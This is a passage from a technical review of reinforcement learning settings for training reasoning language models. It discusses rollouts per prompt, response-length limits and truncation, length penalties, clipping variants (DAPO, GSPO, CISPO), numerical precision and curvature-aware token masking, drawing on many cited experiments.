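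For models that reason about images, *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports almost no gain beyond 8 rollouts per prompt. Compared with 8 rollouts, using 12 lowered the average score on eight tests by 0.1% and using 16 raised it by 0.2%.

Eight rollouts per prompt were clearly too few in another experiment. In *C-GRPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 88.5 ± 0.3 with 32 rollouts and 86.1 ± 0.4 with 8, over three seeds. A method that adjusts the number of rollouts during training reached 88.9 ± 0.2 with an average of 5.8. The number of rollouts seems to matter less than which prompts receive them. The method first has to generate extra responses to measure how often the model succeeds (38,400 in one setting), which reduces the saving.

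Other methods also drop the fixed group size. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), for instance, gives prompts in the same batch different numbers of rollouts. If such methods work reliably, users will have to transfer the settings of the method that chooses n instead of a value of n.

### 512 rollouts per prompt

At the other extreme, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 512 rollouts per prompt to restart progress in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. The model had trained for 3,000 steps with ProRL, a recipe for long runs that uses 16 rollouts per prompt.

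Their argument for large groups starts from the fact that a model's probabilities must add up to one. When an update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, correct answers that no rollout happened to sample can become less likely. Liu and colleagues analyse one update in a simplified setting where each rollout is a single token. The possible loss through an unsampled token of probability p is proportional to

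$$p^2(1-p)^n$$

For a token with probability 0.01, the factor $(1-p)^n$ is 0.85 at 16 rollouts and 0.006 at 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, correct tokens lost probability in small groups but not in very large ones. The analysis explains why more rollouts might help, but it doesn't show how many to use when training a language model.

Liu and colleagues then continued training the stalled model in two ways on 64 GPUs. The results include scores on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

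| Prompts × rollouts | Extra steps | Responses sampled | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before continuing | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 512 × 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 128 × 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 128 × 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With a similar number of responses, the run with larger groups scored higher on all three measures and finished 36 hours sooner. Both runs discarded silent groups and sampled replacements. With 512 rollouts per prompt, 62% of responses were usable, compared with 41% with 16. Generation was also twice as fast, at 72.4 responses per second against 36.5, because many responses to the same prompt can share computation and keep the GPUs busy. Together, these differences gave three times as many usable responses per second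 of generation.

Scores improved much less than speed. After about 140 hours of training with each group size, the run with larger groups scored 0.33 percentage points higher on average across more than 10,000 test items. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the calculation accounts for variation between test items and not between training seeds, so a second pair of runs could give a different gap.

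It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the group size. Rollouts per prompt rose 32-fold while prompts fell to a quarter, so the total batch grew eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate by √8 to match. A larger batch with groups of 16 might have produced some of the same improvement, as it did in ScaleRL.

*BroRL*'s ICML 2026 summary recommends exploring more broadly when progress stalls instead of only training longer. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that large groups help late in a long run. But Liu and colleagues tried only two group sizes, which they name as a main limitation, so 64 or 128 rollouts might have restarted the model's progress just as well.

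## The limit on response length

The batch settings determine how many responses a run generates, and the length limit sets the maximum length of each. A response cut off before its answer normally receives a reward of 0, so the limit affects the reward as well as the compute used.

The main reason for a tight limit is to save training time. Response lengths vary widely, and a trainer that waits for the whole batch is held up by the slowest responses. Longer responses also increase generation's share of the training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured a rise in this share from 49% to 58% when the responses contained longer reasoning, and they cite studies of long outputs in which it exceeded 90%.

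### How truncation changes the reward

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for one problem. Two reach the correct answer after 6,000 tokens, and two reach it by a slower method after 11,000. The other four give a wrong answer after 7,000. The table shows each rollout's reward, followed by its GRPO advantage.

| Rollouts | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 6,000 tokens | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) |
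| 2 correct, 11,000 tokens | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.00) |
| 4 wrong, 7,000 tokens | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) |

The update makes the first 8,000 tokens of the slow solution less likely under the lower limit, as it does for a wrong answer, but more likely under the higher limit. If only the slow method worked, all eight rollouts would earn 0 under the lower limit and the problem would provide no training signal.

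Some trainers leave truncated responses out of the update, so that a long solution that gets cut off doesn't count as a failure. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a model card from the team that built DeepScaleR, reports using this method for a coding model. The model was trained with a limit of 32,000 tokens but could use 64,000 afterwards, so the limit in training can be lower than the limit in use. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) likewise trains coding agents with 64,000 tokens of context and tests them with 128,000, because generating several long rollouts per task takes so much compute.

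Where truncated responses do count as failures, the limit can act as an implicit length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* describes this effect in a 0.8-billion-parameter model that searches Wikipedia, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In every run, hitting the limit and failing to give a valid answer had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. The share of truncated rollouts fell to about 1% when the reward gave partial credit for partly correct answers, but ended at 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% across three seeds when only an exact match counted. This is probably because an exact-match reward gives 0 to a finished wrong answer as well as to a truncated one, so a model that is usually wrong gains little by finishing. The evidence is correlational, and the model may have favoured short responses from the start.

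In other settings, responses grow until they hit the limit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions with a limit of 5,000 tokens. Average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, and by the end of training the limit cut off 35% to 96% of responses, possibly because a grader can give credit to an essay that stops mid-sentence, whereas a mathematics checker needs a final answer.

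Truncation does less harm than the worked example suggests if most long responses are wrong anyway. *FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers on AIME 2024 averaged about 52,600 characters, and its correct ones about 21,900. Wrong answers were also longer than correct ones to the same problem in almost every case, so problem difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap. In a single-seed run with a 4-billion-parameter model, *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports that correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones mostly averaged 9,000 to 12,000, close to the limit. That run penalized length only in correct responses, which may have widened the difference.

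### 14,000 tokens against 32,000

Khatri and colleagues used the ScaleRL recipe to train their 8-billion-parameter model at two response-length limits, keeping the batch size at 768 responses. Raising the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the predicted asymptote from 0.610 to 0.645 and the compute needed to reach half of the total gain from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours.

If both runs started from a pass rate of 0.2, the fitted curves give pass rates after 10,000 GPU-hours of 0.58 for the shorter limit and 0.40 for the longer one. The curves cross at about 40,000 GPU-hours, or between about 28,000 and 50,000 for starting rates between 0 and 0.4. The shorter limit is therefore the better choice for a team with 10,000 GPU-hours, even though the longer one has the higher ceiling. Scores on outside tests followed the same pattern.

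The difference in asymptotes exceeds the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues treat as noise, but they report only one run at the longer limit. If they tested each model at the limit used in its training, some of the difference could come from more room to answer at test time rather than from better training.

They also found that unstable runs tended to have many truncated responses. At a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of responses were truncated, and it did not recover without intervention. Their baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when truncation passed 10%. In the ScaleRL run, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. With the 32,000-token limit, it rose briefly to about 4% and then fell below 2%. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, it stayed below 2% throughout.

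A run with 2,048 responses per batch remained stable with up to about 7% of them truncated. Khatri and colleagues think this was because each batch still had enough complete responses. It is unclear whether truncation causes the breakdown or a model that is already deteriorating starts to write needlessly long responses. They recommend monitoring the truncation rate as a warning sign, which makes sense in either case.

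The 10% threshold doesn't apply to every recipe. Song and colleagues examined DeepScaleR's training logs and found that about 42% of responses hit the 8,000-token limit at the start, yet that model improved a great deal. Truncation that starts high and falls as the model learns to write shorter responses is probably less worrying than truncation that rises during training.

### Raising the limit in stages

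DeepScaleR began with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. Its developers, Luo, Tan and colleagues, wanted to save compute. They estimated that copying DeepSeek-R1's training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours, and their own run took 3,800. But their estimate was for about 8,000 steps, and DeepScaleR ran for about 1,750. Running fewer steps explains a factor of about 4.6 in the eighteenfold saving, which leaves a factor of 4 for shorter responses and everything else.

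The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 33% to 38% to 43% over the three stages. However, the model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, shows that rollouts per prompt also doubled from 8 to 16 when the limit first rose. No control run kept the limit fixed, so the gains could come from the longer limit, the extra rollouts or simply more training. The first stage is also hard to interpret because the card gives a starting score of 22.9%, while Luo and colleagues report 28.8% for the same model elsewhere. The lower score is probably due to the 8,000-token limit cutting off answers, in which case part of the rise to 33% came from learning to finish within the limit.

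Song and colleagues designed FastCuRL to fix the heavy truncation at 8,000 tokens and the collapse in entropy at 24,000 that they saw in DeepScaleR's logs. They noticed that longer problems tended to produce longer responses, so they split the training data by problem length. The model started on short problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then moved to the full dataset at 16,000 and to long problems at 24,000. The limit then returned to 16,000. The resulting model averaged 57.5% on five mathematics tests after about half as many training steps as DeepScaleR, which averaged 56.9%.

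The data and the limit changed together in the early stages, so their effects can't be separated there. The later stages are more informative because Song and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint with several limits and kept the other listed settings the same. The table gives average scores on the five tests, in percent.

| Stage | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
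| Fourth | – | 57.5 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| Fifth | 53.5 | 56.7 | 55.6 | – |

Song and colleagues call 16,000 tokens a possible sweet spot. Its one-point lead over longer limits is about as large as the difference that changing seeds can produce, though it appeared in both stages. The drop in score at 8,000 tokens is harder to attribute to chance. None of the fifth-stage runs in the table improved on the 57.5% they started from. The project's best score, 61.6%, came from a longer fifth stage at the same limit without the KL penalty and entropy bonus, so that gain can't be attributed to the length schedule.

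They also found that entropy fell quickly at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens but stayed stable at 16,000, 20,000 and 24,000. In DeepScaleR's logs, however, they had seen entropy collapse at 24,000, so the limit alone does not determine whether it collapses.

ProRL, which BroRL later continued, also trained in stages. It was meant to keep improving over thousands of steps without becoming unstable. According to *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), it had eight stages, with a limit that rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. ProRL's second version returned to 8,000 and added scheduled length penalties after responses had drifted longer. Because the trainers also changed the number of rollouts per prompt during the run, from 16 to 32 and back, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty, one cannot tell from the final scores how much the length schedule contributed.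 JustRL itself achieved a strong result with a fixed limit of 16,000 tokens, so staging is evidently not necessary.

*ContextBudget* (2026) instead trains search agents under a context limit that tightens from stage to stage, which teaches them to discard material they no longer need.

### Penalties and forced endings

A hard limit treats a response of 7,999 tokens and one of 8,001 completely differently. A length penalty makes the change gradual. Khatri and colleagues tested a version from DAPO:

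$$R_{\text{length}} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{L_{\max}-|o|}{L_{\text{cache}}}-1,\ -1,\ 0\right)$$

Here |o| is the response's length, $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the zone before the limit in which the penalty grows. With their values of 14,000 tokens for $L_{\max}$ and 2,000 for $L_{\text{cache}}$, a response of up to 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 13,000 loses 0.5 and one of 14,000 loses 1. They applied the penalty only to correct answers, which otherwise received a reward of 1, so a correct answer of 13,000 tokens received 0.5, while wrong answers received −1.

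ScaleRL normally uses a forced ending instead. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the trainer inserts a sentence that begins "Okay, time is up" and tells the model to stop thinking and answer. The model then has up to 2,000 tokens for its solution. A model that has already worked out the answer can still state it and earn the reward, whereas under a hard limit it would receive 0. This only works if the model obeys the instruction. Khatri and colleagues suggest that the larger Scout model had so few truncated responses partly because it did.

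In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, replacing the forced ending with the penalty did not improve the result, and the difference in asymptotes was within the noise margin. He et al. found that adding a similar penalty to another recipe, JustRL, lowered its AIME score.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) explains that length penalties can reduce accuracy because the update that shortens responses often points in a different direction from the one that makes them correct. Some lengthening is wasteful, however. The same study found that responses to problems the model could already solve tended to grow longer during training. *SIRI* (2025) compared several methods of shortening responses, and all scored well below DeepScaleR, which had no length penalty. *SIRI*'s own method alternates compression with ordinary training.

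*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent that checks computer code. Without a length control, the agent's median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps, and the share of aborted runs rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, almost entirely because of timeouts. A constant length penalty first cut the median from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, where the average reward peaked at 0.777, and then to 12,900, where the reward had fallen to 0.755. By that stage only 1.1% of runs were aborting, so there was little waste left to remove. The final method switches the penalty on and off to leave some room for long reasoning.

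*LACONIC* (2026) instead adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically during training to hold the average length near a chosen budget. It kept DeepScaleR's model near budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens without changes to any other setting. The paper describes this as length control without hyperparameter tuning, but the user still has to choose the budget, which affects what the model can solve.

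### Limits at an equal token budget

Most experiments compare limits over a fixed number of steps. This favours longer limits, because a run that generates 20,000 tokens per prompt has twice as much text to learn from as one that generates 10,000. A fairer test would use the same total number of tokens for every limit, so runs with a shorter limit could take more steps. Khatri and colleagues come close to this by comparing runs at equal GPU-hours.

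Among experiments from 2026, *DUET* (2026) comes closest to holding the total number of tokens fixed. It divides a shared token budget by choosing which prompts get rollouts and how long each rollout may run. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on MATH, it scored higher with half the token budget than ordinary GRPO did with all of it, and trained 2.51 times faster. Because *DUET* tunes both choices together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from controlling length. There still seems to be no sweep that varies only the length limit while holding total tokens fixed.

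### Why a limit does not carry over

Whether a limit is tight depends on how much the model writes. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO-trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 1,621 tokens per answer. Two MiniCPM runs, trained with a limit of 10,240 tokens, averaged 652 and 831 tokens. A limit of 8,000 tokens would hardly affect these models, but it cut off 42% of the early responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length from a larger model.

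Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

H is the limit on response length, and $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the average number of tokens the starting model needs to reach a correct answer. The researchers used several small models to sample 100 responses to each of 20 problems, then calculated how much the rewards would vary under different limits. There was almost no learning signal when $H/\mathbb{E}[T]$ was below about 0.8, and the signal was strongest when the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

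They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 500 steps at each limit. Accuracy rose sharply as the ratio approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. These runs are more relevant to RLVR than the theory is, because the theory assumes a larger reward for earlier solutions. Since every run had the same number of steps, the results show where a longer limit stops helping, but not which limit gives the best accuracy for a given number of training tokens.

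Suppose one model needs 700 tokens on average to reach a correct answer and another needs 7,000. A limit of 1.5 to 2 times the average would be 1,050 to 1,400 tokens for the first model and 10,500 to 14,000 for the second. Wachi and colleagues model solution lengths with a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. With a shape parameter of 2, 80% of correct solutions fit within 1.5 times the average length and 91% fit within twice the average. Only 6% of the second model's correct solutions would fit within the first model's 1,400-token limit.

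Copying the longer limit to the first model would do much less harm. Nearly all of its correct solutions would fit, and the main drawback would be the compute used on rambling responses. A generous limit therefore transfers better than a tight one. The library defaults are tight. TRL's 256 tokens would give even the first model a ratio of only 0.37, which is in the range where Wachi and colleagues found almost no signal.

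Measuring the average length before training helps only if the test has a generous limit. Under the same gamma distribution, a model whose correct solutions average 7,000 tokens would appear to average only about 4,200 if the test stopped every response at 8,000, because the longest correct solutions would be missing. Multiplying 4,200 by 1.5 to 2 gives a limit of 6,300 to 8,400 tokens, so the original 8,000 would look like a good choice.

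## Reused samples, clipping and numerical precision

A trainer can use each batch for several updates, or generate new responses while it trains on earlier ones, to keep GPUs from sitting idle while the slowest responses finish. Both methods train the model on responses from an older version of itself, and the clipping range limits how much it can still learn from them. A run's sensitivity to that range depends on the form of the loss, and sometimes on the number format of the model's final layer.

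### How samples go out of date

Splitting a batch into mini-batches is the simplest reason a model trains on responses written by an earlier version of itself. *DAPO* (2025) reports a run that generates 8,192 responses at a time (512 prompts with 16 rollouts each) and makes 16 updates from them. By the last update, the model has changed 15 times since it wrote the responses.

Asynchronous training adds a second delay. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate responses and the other 16 to train, and compared two ways of coordinating the groups. In PPO-off-policy-k, the generators write enough responses for k updates, and the trainers then work through them. With k = 8, the generators write 6,144 responses, which the trainers use in eight updates of 768. In PipelineRL-k, the generators run continuously and receive new weights after every update, even in the middle of a response,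 so different parts of a response may come from different versions of the model. The trainers wait if they get k steps ahead of the generators.

The third cause is rounding differences. Generation and training usually run on different software, whose low-level GPU routines (kernels) round numbers differently, so the same weights give a token slightly different probabilities in the two programs. Many training systems keep this difference out of the probability ratio by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software. Khatri and colleagues instead divide the training software's probability by the generation software's, so their ratio reflects rounding differences as well as changes in the weights.

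### One token through four updates

Suppose a trainer splits its batch into four mini-batches, and a token belongs to a correct rollout in the last one. The first three updates use other rollouts, but they change the same weights and happen to make this token more likely.

| Moment | Token's probability | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|
| When the model wrote the response | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| After the first update | 0.107 | 1.07 |
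| After the second | 0.115 | 1.15 |
| After the third | 0.124 | 1.24 |

When the fourth mini-batch arrives, the ratio is already above 1.2. Under a symmetric clipping range of 0.2, the token contributes no gradient to the fourth update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, writes this rule as a mask that multiplies each token's gradient:

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \rho < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

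Where M is 1, the token's gradient has weight ρA. With an advantage A of +1.73, this weight rises from 1.73 at a ratio ρ of 1 to 2.08 at a ratio of 1.2, then drops to zero above that bound. A tiny change in the ratio across the bound therefore moves the weight between its maximum and zero.

### Momentum carries the weights further

AdamW keeps updating the model's weights after clipping removes a token's gradient, because its running average of recent gradients fades gradually. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the weights still move.

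Let β₁ and β₂ be the fractions of the two running averages (of gradients and of squared gradients) that AdamW keeps at each step. If every later gradient is zero, the first average shrinks by β₁ per step and the square root of the second by √β₂. After k clipped updates, the step size relative to the last unclipped one is about

$$\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^k$$

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the first clipped update is still 92% as large as the last unclipped one, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. Together, the five clipped updates move the weights about as far as four unclipped ones would. With ordinary gradient descent and a momentum of 0.9, the first clipped update is 90% as large as the last unclipped one, and the fifth is 59% as large.

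The calculation describes the worst case, in which clipping removes the whole gradient. In a real batch, clipping removes only some tokens' gradients, and the other tokens still update the same weights. Fontana and colleagues derive the effect but don't measure it in training runs, so its practical size is unknown. The effect should matter more in a run with 16 updates per batch than in one with two, because the old policy stays fixed for longer. A clipping range tuned for one number of updates may therefore be wrong for another.

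They also suggest dropping the clip, because GRPO can learn with one update per batch, when the clip has no effect. This argument is weaker for runs that reuse samples.

### A higher upper bound

DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.8 and raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. In the developers' first runs, which used 0.8 and 1.2, the model's entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical responses. They blamed the upper bound, which limits rare tokens much more than common ones. Tokens that reached it had an average probability below 0.2.

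For a token with probability 0.01, the change raises the maximum only from 0.012 to 0.0128. But the limit resets with each new batch of rollouts, so if the token reached its upper bound in ten successive batches, its probability would grow to 0.062 under the old bound and 0.118 under the new one. The developers left the lower bound alone because widening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and the model would stop sampling them.

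Adding the higher clipping bound raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 36% to 38%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. A change of seed can produce a two-point difference on a 30-problem test. The complete DAPO recipe raised the score from 30% to 50%, so most of the 20-point gain came from its other parts.

### Clipping whole responses

GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token. Its developers, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define it as

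$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. If it passes the bound, the whole response drops out of the update.

Switching from GRPO to GSPO without changing the clipping range in effect turns clipping off. Suppose that in a correct response of 1,000 tokens, five have a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1. With a clipping range of 0.2, GRPO removes those five tokens and learns from the other 995. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is only 1.002, far too close to 1 for the same range to remove the response. Zheng and colleagues use 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, which removes the whole response.

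They object to GRPO's use of the ratio as a weight. Reweighting samples from one distribution to represent another relies on averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. They argue that the resulting weights mostly add noise, which accumulates over long responses and can make the model collapse. After a collapse, they could not recover the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the clipping range.

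The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts active for the same response, so token probabilities jumped. GRPO needed a workaround that stored the earlier choice of experts and reused it during training. GSPO trained stably without it and scored higher for the same compute, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the GRPO baseline's clipping range, to 0.2 and 0.27, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

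GSPO may work mainly because it discards outlying responses, rather than because of its sequence-level weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on the same type of model with and without these weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected when the clipping range is very narrow, because most of the remaining responses then have weights close to 1.

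Averaging over a response also hides local changes. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a response can stay inside the range even when some of its tokens have shifted a great deal, because increases and decreases cancel out. When a response leaves the range, clipping also affects its unchanged tokens.

### Capping the weight instead

CISPO, the loss in *MiniMax-M1*, keeps a ratio for each token but never removes a token's gradient. Each token contributes

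$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

where sg, short for stop-gradient, means that the trainer treats the weight as a fixed number. For a token with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1.73, GRPO and DAPO give a gradient weight of zero, and CISPO gives 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.6. If $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 4, a token with a ratio of 6 gets 4 × 1.73 = 6.9. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the cap biases the gradient slightly in exchange for less noise.

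*MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. CISPO's developers ran this test themselves, as the developers of DAPO and GSPO did for their own methods.

### Lag and loss in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues compared all three losses on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which they used to develop ScaleRL. They first found that PipelineRL used compute much more efficiently than PPO-off-policy, because its GPUs spent less time idle and its responses came from more recent weights. Letting the trainers run up to 8 steps ahead worked best, though they report in the appendix that a limit of 4 steps did equally well.

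The evidence that PipelineRL improves efficiency is stronger than the evidence that it raises the asymptote. In the main comparison, the paper describes the two arrangements as having similar asymptotes, but its appendix lists the choice between them as one of the few that change the asymptote. When PPO-off-policy with k = 8 was used in the finished recipe, the asymptote stayed within 0.02 of the original.

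With PipelineRL in place, they replaced the DAPO loss with GSPO or CISPO. Both raised the asymptote by a large margin, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. They then varied the clipping value of each loss.

| Loss | What happens past the bound | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | the token drops out | a range of upper bounds, with 0.26 used afterwards | the asymptote rises to a peak, then falls |
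| GSPO | the response drops out | scales of 1e-4 and 1e-3, then 4e-3 and 5e-3 | the smaller scale does worse; 4e-3 and 5e-3 are nearly equal |
| CISPO | the weight stays at the cap | 4, 5 and 8 | no significant difference |

The DAPO result is the most worrying for anyone who copies settings. A poor clipping bound lowered the performance that the run was approaching, so more compute would not make up the difference, whereas a poor learning rate may only slow a run.

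The clipping range Zheng and colleagues published for GSPO did not transfer to Khatri and colleagues' model. It was about ten times too small, although nearby values worked about equally well once the scale was right. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Khatri and colleagues' ratios also reflect numerical differences between generator and trainer, and a lag of up to eight steps, so they need a wider range. Another is that the models differed.

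CISPO is probably insensitive to the choice of cap because the cap rarely takes effect. A token's probability has to quadruple within a few small updates to reach even the lowest of the three caps. The test therefore shows that any generous cap works, but a cap of 1.2 might behave quite differently.

Several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs also diverged midway through training. Restarting from a checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The Scout result conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' report that GSPO solves the stability problem for mixture-of-experts models. Khatri and colleagues looked for a programming error and found none, and they chose CISPO partly because of this instability.

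In the finished recipe, the choice of loss mattered much less. Switching back from CISPO to DAPO left the asymptote about the same and lowered the efficiency exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs reached half their eventual gain at 2,500 GPU-hours, the CISPO run would reach 91% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and the DAPO run 89%. Khatri and colleagues still prefer CISPO because it performs this well without a careful search for the clipping value.

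### The precision of the final layer

The final layer of a language model produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In the 16-bit BF16 format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If an unlikely token's logit is close to 20.06, halfway between two BF16 numbers, the generator may round it down to 20 and the trainer up to 20.125. The ratio of the trainer's probability for that token to the generator's is then $e^{0.125} = 1.13$, although the model's weights have not changed. Rounding alone has moved the ratio more than halfway from 1 to the usual clipping bound of 1.2. In FP32, numbers of that size are about 0.000002 apart.

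Khatri and colleagues followed *MiniMax-M1* in computing the final layer in FP32 in both programs. This raised their baseline's asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the finished ScaleRL recipe.

The losses may explain the difference. The baseline used DAPO's clipping, in which a small error near the bound can remove a token's gradient. ScaleRL uses CISPO, in which the same error changes the token's weight by a few percent. Khatri and colleagues report large gains from FP32 with GRPO and DAPO losses, which fits this account. However, ScaleRL differs from the baseline in several other ways, and removing FP32 hurt Scout even with the full recipe. Anyone considering BF16 for the final layer would need to test it with their own loss and model.

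The baseline figures are also less certain than those for the full recipe. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while versions with an upper bound of 0.26, the FP32 layer or CISPO lasted about 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 GPU-hours respectively. Fitting an asymptote to such short runs means extrapolating far beyond the data, and the 0.02 error margin comes from the stable recipe. The rise of 0.09 is probably too large to be an artefact, but its size may be inaccurate.

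The mismatch can also arise before the final layer. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) ran a Jais language model on Nvidia and AMD chips and computed selected parts in FP32. Using FP32 for the attention and normalization layers reduced the differences in the output, but using it for the final layer had little effect. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but it suggests that an FP32 final layer will help less where earlier layers cause most of the error.

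Trainers can also correct for the mismatch instead of reducing it. They multiply each gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's, and either cap this weight or discard responses for which it is too large. Each method adds a setting, and the TRL examples in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* use a cap of 5 and a cutoff of 3.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. An error that doubles a token's odds raises its probability from 1% to nearly 2%, but from 99% to only about 99.5%. The paper therefore caps the underlying error, which requires choosing a threshold and a small numerical floor.

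### Masking tokens to allow larger steps

Clipping compares the current model with an older one, so it acts only after the policy has moved. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, instead predict the effect of an update before making it. Their method, CAPO (Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization), estimates two quantities for each token:

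$$m_H = g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta, \qquad m_F = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta$$

Here Δ is the weight change that Adam would make for that token and g is the gradient. The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, which an ordinary update does not use. $m_H$ predicts the change in the objective. The Fisher matrix F measures how strongly the weights affect the model's probabilities, so $m_F$ approximates the KL divergence between the policy before and after the step. CAPO leaves a token out of the update if $m_F$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_F$ or $|m_H|$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_H$.

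These matrices would be far too large for a whole language model, so CAPO uses only the final layer and never writes the matrices out in full. The calculation adds about 3% to training time.

Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with two combinations of settings, using five seeds:

| Regime | Learning rate | Responses per update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3e-6 | 1,152 | GRPO is stable but learns slowly |
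| Aggressive | 1.5e-5 | 96 | GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE collapse; CAPO stays stable |

The aggressive regime is more extreme than its fivefold increase in learning rate suggests, because its batch is also 12 times smaller. Under the square-root rule, the learning rate for that batch would be about 8.7e-7, and the regime's 1.5e-5 is 17 times that. CAPO avoided collapse by masking at most about 8% of tokens early in training and under 2% later. Adding the same mask to Dr. GRPO and to REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, prevented their collapse too.

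This is good evidence that an algorithm can widen the range of usable settings, but the efficiency gain is harder to interpret. CAPO matched conservative GRPO with 30 times fewer responses on MATH and 9 times fewer on a set of eight tests. Its batches were 12 times smaller, so it took 40% as many updates as GRPO on MATH but a third more on the eight tests. Melo and colleagues report no settings between the two regimes, so a moderately faster GRPO run might have closed part of the gap.

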